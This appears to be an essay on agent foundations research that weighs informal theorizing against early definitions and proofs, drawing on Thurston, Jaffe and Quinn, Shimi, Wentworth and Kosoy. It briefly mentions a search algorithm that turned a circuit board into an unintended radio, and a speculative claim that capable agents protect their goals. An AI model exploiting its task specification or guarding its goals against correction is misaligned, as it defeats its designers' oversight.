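# When informal theorizing helps and when it hinders research on the foundations of agency

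## What informal theorizing, formalization and agent foundations are

Agent foundations is a small research field that tries to describe mathematically what an agent is, how it should decide, and how it can reason about itself and about facts it has not yet worked out. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a chess program. The field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, and most researchers in the field hope their results will one day help engineers build safe AI systems.

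Much of what agent foundations researchers write is informal theorizing, which means reasoning with concepts that have no exact definition yet or with arguments that are not full proofs. Some of it is formalization, which replaces an informal concept or claim with an exact mathematical definition or statement. They disagree about how long a researcher may theorize informally before colleagues have a right to ask for definitions and proofs.

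### From an idea to a use

Suppose two people want to share a cake fairly. "Fairly" is vague, so the first step is to define it exactly. We can call a division among *n* people fair if each of them values their own piece at 1/*n* of the whole cake or more. We can then state a theorem: if one person cuts and the other chooses, each can guarantee themselves a fair piece. The proof is that the cutter can make two pieces that she values equally, so she gets half whichever one remains. The chooser takes the piece he prefers, and because the two pieces add up to the whole cake, that piece is worth at least half to him. The argument could also be written in a formal language so that a computer program can verify every step, which would make it a machine-checked proof. A separate step is to use the method to divide a real cake.

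A vague idea can develop into an exact definition, a theorem, a proof, a machine-checked proof and finally a use in the world. These stages can come in a different order. For example, parents surely let one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece without having seen the theorem. Plenty of good mathematics never reaches the last stage.

Rigor is the standard that lets a reader check every step of an argument against stated definitions and assumptions. Landsman's *Rigour from rules*, a 2025 essay on mathematical physics, traces it to rules of deduction and definitions. In principle, a proof is rigorous when each step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule, so that anyone who knows the rules can check it. In practice, hardly any mathematicians write this way, because a fully formal proof hides the idea that makes the theorem true. Proofs in journals are informal by this strict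 measure, and some of their steps may be hard to verify or wrong. But formal proofs can be extremely long, which makes mistakes more likely, and a single mistake means the proof is not a valid derivation, whereas an ordinary proof with a small mistake can still give good grounds for believing its conclusion.

A researcher can therefore be loose at any one of these steps and exact at the rest. For example, AIXI, a model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has an exact formula. One direct way to adapt it to an agent that is part of its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. This version is also exactly defined, but according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people in the field usually assumed that it would fail and had not proved it.

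It is just as common for an exact proof to concern a notion that has no definition. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe *Embedded Agency* as an "informal survey", yet it contains a program a few lines long and a proof that the program, offered a choice between $5 and $10, takes the $5 if it has enough time to search for proofs. The proof is exact, but the example concerns what *would* have happened had the program chosen otherwise, and that notion is undefined. The reasoning can also be loose when the inputs are precise, as when an engineer measures a beam to the millimeter and relies on a formula that nobody has derived. Even with a machine-checked proof of the cake theorem, a family can be careless about what they apply it to.

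### Three kinds of error

A proof error is a step that does not follow, which leaves the stated theorem unproved and possibly false. For example, someone might extend the cake theorem to three people by having the first cut three pieces and the other two choose in turn, arguing that anyone who chooses gets at least a third. This is wrong because the second chooser may value the piece already taken at nine tenths of the cake, so both remaining pieces together are worth only a tenth to them.

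A definition error is an exact definition that fails to capture the concept its author had in mind. Under the 1/*n* definition, a three-way division of a cake counts as fair to a woman who values her own piece at a third of the cake, even if she values her brother's piece at the other two thirds. If "fair" was supposed to mean that nobody prefers somebody else's piece, the definition is wrong. The problem cannot arise with two people, because anyone who values their own piece at half or more must value the other at half or less. Checking the proof of the two-person theorem would therefore not reveal the error, since the theorem is true and the proof is sound.

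An interpretation error is reading more about the world into a correct theorem than it proves. A mediator who relies on cut-and-choose to divide a pair of shoes makes this error, because the proof assumes that the parts together are worth as much as the whole, and a single shoe is worth almost nothing. Landsman quotes an 1899 letter in which the mathematician David Hilbert wrote that if love, law and chimney sweeps stood in the relations that the axioms of geometry require of points, Pythagoras' theorem would hold for them too. The proof does not show whether any real thing stands in those relations.

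An independent check is any test of a claim other than its own argument: a calculation, a second derivation, an experiment. Writing down numbers for the three cake-eaters (90, 5 and 5 percent for the last chooser) shows that the theorem is false without anyone having to find the bad step. Proof errors are the easiest of the three kinds of error to catch by machine. Definition errors are harder to catch because someone has to compare an exact definition with an inexact notion. Landsman, following Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, describes the definition of a familiar notion as a "making definite" of something vague. Some notions are much harder to make definite than others, and "agent" looks like one of the harder ones. It seems closer to the continuum (the unbroken line of real numbers), whose right definition divided some of the greatest mathematicians of the last century,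 than to the prime numbers, whose definition was never in doubt.

### The three problems of agent foundations

The usual way to make a good decision is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the best expected result. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda that shaped the field, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) object that "what would happen" is undefined when the agent is a deterministic program, because such a program only ever takes one of those actions.

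The gap matters most when other parties can predict the agent. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, played by a program against a perfect copy of itself. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. If the program treats its copy's move as fixed, defecting earns it a dollar more whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so the only possible results are $2 each and $1 each, and this reasoning leads to the worse one. To do better, a theory has to handle logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give. A theory can easily stipulate that identical copies move together, but it is much less clear how it should treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that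 matches the agent's choice 98% of the time.

Ordinary probability theory does not fill the gap. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows itself well enough to be certain it will not take action *A*. To find the chance of some result *B* given *A*, it would have to compute

P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*) = 0/0,

which has no value.

The problem of logical uncertainty concerns mathematical facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not worked out. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box with a chute at the top, two chutes at the bottom and an elaborate contraption inside. Drop in a ball, and it comes out on one side or the other. Standard probability theory covers doubt about which contraption is in the box. It leaves no room for someone who knows the contraption down to the last lever and still cannot tell where the ball will emerge, because it assumes that a reasoner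 knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Nobody does, and a program that tries to foresee what another program will do is in exactly this position. What is wanted is a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Two things make this hard: a limited reasoner cannot check all the implications that would keep its probabilities consistent, and it is unclear what probabilities it should start from. (The best-known proposal, logical induction, dates from 2016.)

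The remaining problem is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant introduce this problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to change, and is smaller than that world.

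Alexei already has a good theory, AIXI. Its formula covers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> so that simpler worlds count for more, and selects the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI itself is not in any of the worlds the formula covers. AIXI does not work for Emmy. She cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world, so she cannot use the textbook method of listing the possible worlds and crossing off those that the evidence rules out. To replace the list, Soares and Fallenstein ask which worlds contain a given algorithm, which of those count as simple, and how to score an agent that lives in one.

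The problems are connected. An agent that is smaller than its world cannot compute everything that follows from its beliefs about that world, so it is logically uncertain. The agent is also part of that world, so it needs counterfactuals about itself to work out what it ought to do.

### Who works on them, and why

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* dates the institute's focus on agent foundations to 2013. The name came in July 2016, when MIRI retitled its agenda to distinguish it from a second one, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that the institute's leadership had decided to part ways with the agent foundations team. Independent researchers and a few small groups continue the work. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference in March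 2026, the third in its series, with places for about 35 people.

Soares and Fallenstein's argument that this work matters for safety starts from the limits of testing. They describe an experiment in which a search algorithm, asked to design an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A system more capable than its designers could find stranger solutions with much worse results, so good behavior in tests is not enough. The designers also need to understand exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve.

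Chess is their model of such understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves and works backward from the end. The full tree is far too large to build, but with Shannon's description programmers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate.

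How exact the theory has to be depends on what one hopes to get from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four hopes that the debate had often conflated. The most modest is that the research yields some useful understanding along the way. Another is deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense, which could succeed without producing a precise theory. The two more ambitious hopes require a precise theory, either one exact enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up or one that predicts the behavior of any agent, including those that engineers have built by methods they do not understand.

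*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay by a researcher in the field, describes the work as an attempt to understand something in the real world by almost exclusively mathematical methods, when researchers are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones. The work is therefore exposed to both definition errors and interpretation errors. One critic replied that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that isn't justified until people know the model fits the problem.

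At which step, and for which claims, should researchers demand exactness? One answer is that they should develop informal ideas well before they try to prove anything, because a definition chosen while they are still confused will probably define the wrong thing. Another is that they should insist on definitions and proofs early, because without them nobody can tell whether an idea is insightful or confused. A third is that even a correct theorem about agents needs testing outside mathematics before anyone relies on it.

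## The case for letting informal ideas run ahead of proof

Defenders of informal theorizing disagree with their critics about when proof should come, but hardly any of them oppose proof itself. They think that if a field insists on proof too early, its researchers will prove a lot about the wrong objects, or prove the right things in a way that nobody else can use.

The best-known defense of letting informal ideas run ahead of proof is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed in 1993 that mathematicians keep speculation clearly apart from proved results, and they used some of Thurston's work as an example of what worried them. Thurston answered with an account of what he thought mathematicians were trying to achieve. People who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration*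 (2026) points out. This matters because much of his evidence comes from his own career.

### What mathematicians produce

Thurston criticizes a popular picture in which mathematicians start from definitions and axioms, state the important questions as exact propositions, and look for deductions that settle them. This picture, which he calls the definition-theorem-proof model, does not explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn added speculation to it, but Thurston thinks their version still misidentifies what mathematicians produce. He compares the mistake to that of people new to computers, who sometimes printed out the first 10,000 primes and then found they had no use for the printout because they wanted to understand something. For Thurston, mathematical work succeeds when it helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

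Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four-color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring regions must differ. Thurston thinks the critics had little doubt that the theorem was true but wanted a proof that a person could understand. AI has made this complaint common again. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) considers a long machine-checked proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the tool. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists object that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding.

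Thurston's main example of understanding is the derivative. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, as speed at an instant, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or as what appears when one looks at the curve under stronger and stronger microscopes. One can also think of it as a set of rules for manipulating symbols. The exact definition is that *f*′(*x*) = *d* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

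|(*f*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *f*(*x*))/Δ*x* − *d*| < ε whenever 0 < |Δ*x*| < δ.

Thurston lists several ways of thinking about the derivative and warns that the differences between them "start to evaporate" once somebody translates them into formal definitions. A student who knows only the ε-δ definition has the full logical content but may have no idea what the derivative is for.

The example also supports waiting. Mathematicians can tell the definition is good because it agrees with the ideas of slope, speed and the rest. Someone who wrote it down without those ideas would have had nothing to compare it with.

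### Two fields, two ways of publishing

Thurston first worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers somewhat like the pages of a book. As a young mathematician he proved a series of dramatic theorems, including an exact condition for when a space has a foliation, and published at least the most important ones. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

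He blamed his papers rather than a lack of good questions in the field. He had written them in a conventional, forbidding style for readers who already shared his background, and they contained remarks that remained mysterious to most readers, such as the claim that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had also thought his colleagues wanted only answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) treats the episode as typical, on the grounds that mathematicians choose problems when they are assured of a "contact of minds" with their audience.

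William Thurston conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces have a certain kind of geometric structure, and two or three years later he proved it for Haken manifolds. He was then slow to publish proofs. Instead, he mailed notes on his way of thinking to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he lectured to anyone who would listen. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, while other parts were quicker to explain to analysts. Other mathematicians found their own proofs of the Haken case, and the subject thrived.

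This is good evidence that correct proofs are not enough to keep a field active. It is weaker evidence for theorizing before proving, because Thurston had proofs both times. The second time, he changed the order in which he shared things. He also checked the Haken proof at length and tested it against independent information, and he says he does not want a weaker standard of proof. Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), complained that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", their phrase for being honest about what one has proved. I think their complaint is fair, at least about foliations.

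### Atiyah and the buccaneers

Michael Atiyah argued in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) that mathematicians must be ready to act in a "more buccaneering style" in the early stages, because new ideas are likely to be dubious while people are still creating them. He accused Jaffe and Quinn of a sanitized view that condemns mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He pointed to Leonhard Euler, who got good results from series that have no sum in the ordinary sense, and to Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose insights went beyond what he had proved.

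Atiyah's most useful example is W. V. D. Hodge's theory of harmonic forms, which connects the shape of a space with the solutions of certain equations on it. Hodge's own proof was "essentially faulty", according to Atiyah, because he did not know enough of the analysis it required. Better analysts later supplied correct proofs, and Hodge kept his reputation. The faulty proof did little damage because Hodge had the right concepts and was trying to prove a true theorem. An error in his definitions would have been worse, because better analysis could not turn a proof about the wrong object into a proof about the right one.

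Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish what they have proved from what they have made plausible. He also noted that mathematicians had since confirmed many of the physicists' heuristic formulas by other methods, so the physicists could find out when they were wrong. Armand Borel, writing in the same collection, disliked prescriptions as much as Atiyah did, but he suspected that a lack of solid foundations and proofs was harming Thurston's program.

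Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory, described a conversation with Atiyah in Riyadh in 1982 about how they did research. Mac Lane found the right definitions first and then worked out what he could calculate with them, while Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation, guessed what might be true, and reached the definitions and proofs last. Mac Lane attributed this to the difference between algebra and geometry, and added that they fully agreed on the goal of proving theorems. Both approaches can clearly succeed, but Mac Lane's is harder to use in a field whose members do not yet know which definitions they need.

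### Deconfusion

MIRI thought agent foundations was such a field. Several MIRI staff wrote the fullest account of deconfusion in 2018, and it was published under the name of Nate Soares, who ran the institute at the time.

Soares uses infinity as an example of a topic on which people used to talk nonsense. A child may accept that 8 + ∞ = ∞, subtract infinity from both sides, and conclude that 8 = 0. Soares recalls having thoughts like this at ten, and says that the best mathematicians of 1700 had them too. By twenty he no longer did, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3, … gives a list that still pairs off exactly with the original, so 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true in that sense. The child's mistake is subtracting infinity. Removing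 every number from the original list leaves nothing, but removing every number after the eighth leaves eight. Both remove an infinite collection from an infinite collection, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer.

The confusions about agency are harder to state. MIRI wants to say that a person reasons about the real world and a Go program does not, but it then has to explain the difference. A person's hypotheses don't need to include an exact description of reality, since ancient people reasoned well with no idea that physical equations might describe the universe. Perhaps a person's mind contains a small representation of the whole of reality, but then somebody has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Someone who wrote down a definition today would probably exclude the hunter-gatherer or include the chessboard,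 and would then prove theorems about that flawed definition.

Some people in the field dislike the slogan "we are confused about agency." *We are confused about agency*, a post questioning the slogan, notes that people usually offer it in support of a particular research agenda. It also doubts that "confused" is the right word, since it suggests that researchers lack even the concepts to begin. One reply was that researchers do have a theory, expected utility maximization (choosing whatever has the best average outcome by the agent's own values), and that its anomalies are clues to a better one. If that is right, there is less reason to stay informal, because anomalies show up most clearly in a theory precise enough to be shown wrong.

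Soares also appeals to the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the intuitions in three lines of mathematics. Archimedes could solve some calculus problems thousands of years before calculus became a teachable method. These examples support starting informally, but they also show the drawbacks of remaining informal. MIRI itself credits the eventual formalization with letting researchers pass the ideas on accurately and build on them quickly. Faraday also had a laboratory, where he could find out by experiment when his intuition was wrong.

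### Two traps

In 2021 Adam Shimi, who came to the field from a PhD in theoretical computer science, described what goes wrong when people like him give in to the temptation to write equations at once. Mathematics had given him a systematic way to check solutions in his old subject, but in the new one an argument would seem to make sense until a colleague asked what a word meant, and he found he had no argument.

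Shimi calls one trap obsessive formalization. A researcher hastily improvises a definition, then studies it because that feels secure, and forgets to check whether it fits the idea that prompted it. Shimi admits he did this with "goal-directedness", the property of acting as if in pursuit of a goal. He even argued at length that he could clarify the concept without looking at what anyone wanted it for, but later decided he was wrong.

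The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi thinks that most deconfusion needs only basic objects such as graphs and probability distributions, and that an elegant model fails if it loses a crucial detail. A theorem that covers every topological space is unnecessary if only Euclidean spaces will ever come up.

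Shimi suggests three remedies. The first is to imagine that the definition is wrong and look for where it fails. He did this with a definition of goal-directedness by searching for cases in which it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The second is to build several toy models that contradict each other, so that nobody becomes too attached to one. The third, which he got from Scott Garrabrant, a coauthor of *Embedded Agency*, is to hold off on formalizing for some time. Much like Atiyah, Garrabrant told him that his work involves the kind of abstraction common in category theory, except that he keeps the ideas and problems vague until everything crystallizes into its final form.

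Shimi gives different advice to people from philosophy and the social sciences, who rarely formalize too soon. He tells them to make more mathematical models.

There is also a case for doing mathematics early without expecting to keep the definitions. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* compares much of the field's mathematics to gazing into a crystal ball, because researchers study one thing in the hope of getting ideas about another. On this account, MIRI studied logical induction to become less confused about embedded agents, not to build anything directly from it. The danger is that researchers become too interested in the mathematics itself. The post blames this for stalling academic learning theory, where tools that were once useful for finding ideas now have prestigious open problems of their own. This is Shimi's obsessive formalization on the scale of a discipline, and a community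 can fall into it even if each member had a sensible reason for starting the mathematics.

### When a definition fits the wrong idea

John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, has the most concrete argument against improvised definitions. In his invented example, engineers at Bell Telephone must make sure that a signal *Y*, which an enemy can see, contains no information about a secret message *X*. They pick the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, as their measure of information. They design the system so that the correlation is zero, but the enemy still reads the messages.

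A small example shows how this can happen. Let *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let *Y* = *X*². The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is

E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*] = E[*X*³] − 0 × 2/3 = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.

But an enemy who sees *Y* = 0 knows that *X* is 0, and one who sees *Y* = 1 knows that it isn't.

Claude Shannon's mutual information gets this right. It is the average number of bits needed to communicate *X*, minus the average number needed if the receiver already knows *Y*. Here *X* has three equally likely values, so communicating it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. A receiver who knows *Y* needs nothing more when *Y* = 0, which happens a third of the time, and one bit for the sign when *Y* = 1. That averages 2/3 of a bit, so *Y* carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits of information about *X*.

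The engineers chose badly because their arguments for correlation, though sensible, also fit other measures. For example, correlation is zero whenever the two quantities are independent, but so is the correlation between *e*<sup>*X*</sup> and *e*<sup>*Y*</sup>, and the engineers had no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice matters because the squared correlation in the example above is 0 for *X* and *Y* but about 0.07 for the exponentials. By contrast, only one formula satisfies Shannon's argument about message length. Wentworth borrows an analogy from Shimi, in which the intuitive arguments are equations and the definition is their solution. If the equations have many solutions and a researcher picks one, there is little reason to expect it to behave as the original concept would in a new situation.

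Wentworth therefore advises working on the intuitive arguments until they settle the definition. He admits that he spent months manipulating symbols without making progress because he did not yet know what he was looking for. One commenter objected that this kind of calculation is how people build intuition. Wentworth partly agreed, but thought it rarely suffices for hard problems, where the space of possible expressions is far too large to search blindly.

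A more serious objection is that Shannon's definition doesn't match the intuition either. Mutual information captures links that correlation misses, but it also counts links that nobody can use. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a number so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backward from the result. Another commenter suggested picking a random number *X*, computing hash(*X*) and hash(*X* + 1), and deleting *X*. The two results share a great deal of mutual information, since someone with unlimited time could try every number until one produced hash(*X*), add one, and compute the other. For anyone with a real computer, the two results might as well be unrelated.

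I find this objection hard to answer. Shannon's argument does pick out a single formula, but it implicitly assumes a reasoner who can compute anything, and agent foundations is largely about reasoners who cannot. An argument can therefore fully settle a definition for the wrong case. The objection is also a reason not to wait too long to formalize, because the commenter could construct the counterexample only once there was an exact definition.

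Wentworth suggests starting with one application of a concept, working out what it requires, and then carrying those requirements over to other applications. He does not expect to get a good account of a concept from fewer than three applications, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. The applications should feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing.

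A researcher who studied only noisy channels would have settled on a definition of information too soon, because other problems need different measures. Someone sending messages through a noisy channel wants mutual information, which gives the highest rate at which messages can get through. Someone hiding a secret from an enemy with limited computing power wants a measure that ignores links the enemy cannot find. A third person has to make a decision that depends on the size of a number from 1 to 10. Learning that the number is odd and learning that it is above five each provide one bit, but only the second is much help. Wentworth replied to this last case that a thing's rough size, such as the height of a wall, affects far more of the world than whether the wall has an odd or even number of bricks. That may well be right, but it adds a requirement that Shannon's formula does not contain.

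### Could a clear thinker always write it down?

One of Shimi's readers used the idea of deconfusion to argue against him. The reader said that somebody who has truly stopped being confused about a concept should need little further effort to formalize it, and that if they can't, they should suspect they are still confused. On this view, even a formalism that looks premature is worth producing, because the attempt tests whether the researcher understands as much as they think. In a well-known version of this test, from MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the standard is whether you understand the property well enough to write a computer program that has it.

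Shimi conceded that a *completely* clear concept should admit a mathematical model or a program, but he argued that partial clarity still has value. People clarify a concept for a purpose, and many purposes do not need an exact definition. He listed ideas that AI safety researchers use all the time without a full formalization, such as deception and convergent subgoals (things, like resources, that help with almost any goal). MIRI gives a similar example. In 1998, it says, conversations about the risks of AI went in circles, with people objecting that the economy was already superintelligent or that someone could just unplug the machine. Progress made mostly in prose later let a 14-year-old skip most of that by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

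So the two agree about where the work should end up, and the reader's test remains a good one as long as failing it counts as a warning and doesn't end the project. Shimi's answer depends on being able to test a clarified idea against the purpose it serves. A programmer who clarifies a concept to write software soon finds out whether it works. In 2018, MIRI's purpose was to help people build safe AI systems more capable than any that existed, so it could not yet test its ideas on one. It acknowledged that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

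## The case for precise definitions and proofs early

A field that cannot yet run experiments needs another way to find out when its ideas are wrong. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical Mathematics*, argue that mathematicians use proof for this. They divide mathematical work into two stages. Mathematicians first develop intuitions, make conjectures and sketch reasons for believing them, then correct the conjectures and make them reliable by proving them. Jaffe and Quinn call the first, speculative stage "theoretical", a word they borrow from physics, where theorists speculate and experimentalists check.

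Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for science. A proof shows that a claim is reliable, as a laboratory test would, and the search for one often leads to unexpected discoveries. Physicists can work with loose arguments because experiments will eventually expose a bad theory. But Jaffe and Quinn were writing about string theorists and others who studied things no experiment could reach, such as the creation of universes. These physicists had started to produce striking conjectures about knots and other mathematical objects, and mathematicians had taken over the experimentalists' role of checking their work. Jaffe and Quinn thought that a group of theorists could not last long without either experiments or proofs to check its claims.

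Agent foundations researchers are in a similar position when they write about systems that nobody has built. The comparison fits them less well in one respect, because a proof starts from given definitions and can't show that a concept is wrong for the world, as an experiment can. That hardly mattered for knots, which already had a good definition.

### The cost of unlabeled speculation

Jaffe and Quinn like conjectures. They praise the Weil conjectures, which gave algebraic geometers a program that Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne carried out. Everyone knew these were conjectures, and the main credit went to the people who proved them. Jaffe and Quinn think problems start when someone presents speculation as an established result.

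One harm of announcing a result without publishing a proof is that other people stop working on the problem. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that they had shown that phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water, occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove the same thing, but they stopped. They resumed two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos published a retraction.

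The way mathematicians assign credit makes the problem worse. Proving a famous colleague's conjecture earns credit for a theorem, but if the colleague has already claimed the theorem, the same work counts as filling in details, so sensible people work on something else and the gap stays open. Jaffe and Quinn say this is how a field becomes a "dead area". They blame Henri Poincaré's brilliant but sketchy 1895 paper for topology's slow start over the next fifteen or twenty years, and say the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of speculation. They also say Thurston's unpublished proof for Haken manifolds became a roadblock, which is hard to reconcile with Thurston's account of a thriving subject.

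Unlabeled speculation also makes the literature less useful. Mathematicians can rely on a published theorem without checking it themselves because serious errors in good journals are rare. If errors became even somewhat common, mathematicians would have to spend much more time checking results or adopt crude rules about whom to trust. Many already treated every paper by the physicist Edward Witten as speculative, which Jaffe and Quinn thought unfair to him.

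Their last worry is that students who copy the speculation without first doing a lot of disciplined work can end up manipulating jargon. Most successful speculators in mathematics got their intuition and taste from doing that work first.

Jaffe and Quinn picked these cases themselves, and they admit that in several of them the original insight was right. Their most instructive case may be one where the mistake did little harm. In 1910 Max Dehn published a faulty proof of a lemma about disks in three-dimensional spaces. After someone found the error, mathematicians came to regard the lemma as an important conjecture, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957. Dehn had stated exactly what he thought was true, so when his proof failed, others knew what they had to prove.

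### Labels and shared credit

The remedies are modest and would let a mathematician speculate for an entire career, since they don't require anyone to prove anything sooner. Authors should either give a complete proof or admit that their work is incomplete and leave a major share of the credit for whoever completes it. In speculative work, they should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". The title should ideally include a word like "speculative", so that readers see the warning even in a citation. Journals should publish an announcement of results only if it summarizes a full paper that a journal has accepted.

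In their 1994 *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed with Atiyah that suppressing speculation would ruin mathematics, but denied that labeling it as speculation would suppress it. René Thom had remarked that "rigor" made him think of rigor mortis. They accepted the association and compared mathematics to a tree that is alive only in its leaves and a thin layer around the wood. They argued that the dead wood should be sound before it dies because it holds up the rest of the tree.

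They also suggested why so few of their critics had noticed a problem. Powerful mathematicians can judge new work for themselves and throw out the errors, but those far from the main centers or in later generations have to rely on what is in print.

Jaffe and Quinn made the same point in reply to Thurston, who had pointed out that experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They answered that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the following year, so the experts were right about the theorem, although the proof they had believed was unfinished, as Jaffe and Quinn said.

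Agent foundations researchers already follow much of Jaffe and Quinn's advice about labels. Many posts in the field, including *Modeling versus Implementation*, open with a note on their "epistemic status", meaning how confident the author is. But labels revive a dead area only if somebody else can prove the conjecture. Suppose an author claims that capable agents tend to protect their goals, and labels the claim speculative. The label is honest, but nobody can prove or refute the claim until someone defines "agent" and "goal". Mathematicians in 1993 mostly had their definitions already, but agent foundations researchers need to supply them before Jaffe and Quinn's system can work.

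### Requirements stated as theorems

Vanessa Kosoy is trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents, starting from AIXI and asking what would have to change for the theory to describe real agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that such a theory would let researchers prove that a design is safe within a model, or at least state a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do. They still could not be certain that the design was safe, but all the remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions. She thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption.

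Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that, without a theory, debates about whether a design is safe come down to "hand waving philosophical arguments". Data alone would not settle them, because a trend that holds for today's systems can break when the systems become more capable or engineers switch to different algorithms. She also wants experiments, but thinks people can extrapolate from them reliably only with a theory of why the trend holds.

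Her requirements take the form of guarantees. AIXI does best on average across all the worlds its formula covers, but this does not tell us how well it does in any particular world, and we live in only one. Kosoy wants a guarantee for every world in some large class. The usual kind is a regret bound. An agent's regret after *T* steps is the reward that the best strategy for that world would have earned, minus the reward that the agent earned. A typical bound is

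regret(*T*) ≤ *C*√*T* in every world in the class,

where *C* is a constant. The average loss per step is then at most *C*/√*T*, which shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. If *C* is 10, an agent loses at most 0.1 per step on average over its first 10,000 steps.

A bound like this gives an exact meaning to "the agent learns" and shows how much experience the agent needs. That matters if the plan is for an AI to learn human values, because an informal claim that it will learn them leaves open whether it will take a week or a million years.

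Stating the requirement exactly also shows that it cannot be met for all of AIXI's worlds. Kosoy's example is a trap, a choice that the agent cannot undo. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right door to nothing forever, and in another world the doors are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in opens the left door with some probability *p*. Over *T* steps, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*T* in the first world and *pT* in the second. These add up to *T*, so whatever algorithm the agent uses, its expected regret is at least *T*/2 in at least one of the worlds, and its average regret per step does not shrink as *T* grows.

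Kosoy shows that an agent can be slow to learn a world even if the world has no traps, is simple to describe and is easy to move around in. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only to someone who enters a password of 20 binary digits, and makes them start again after each wrong attempt. A few rules and the 20 digits describe this world completely, and anyone who knows the password is never more than about 40 keystrokes from the reward. But there are about a million possible passwords, so an agent that doesn't know the right one will need about half a million attempts on average. Adding a digit doubles that number but makes the world only slightly more complex.

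Kosoy concludes that both examples reveal a fault in the usual definition of a guarantee rather than in the agents. This is good evidence for formalizing early. "A good agent should learn about its world" sounds reasonable, and its problems appeared only when somebody wrote down an exact version. Finding them took a few lines of arithmetic and didn't require building an agent.

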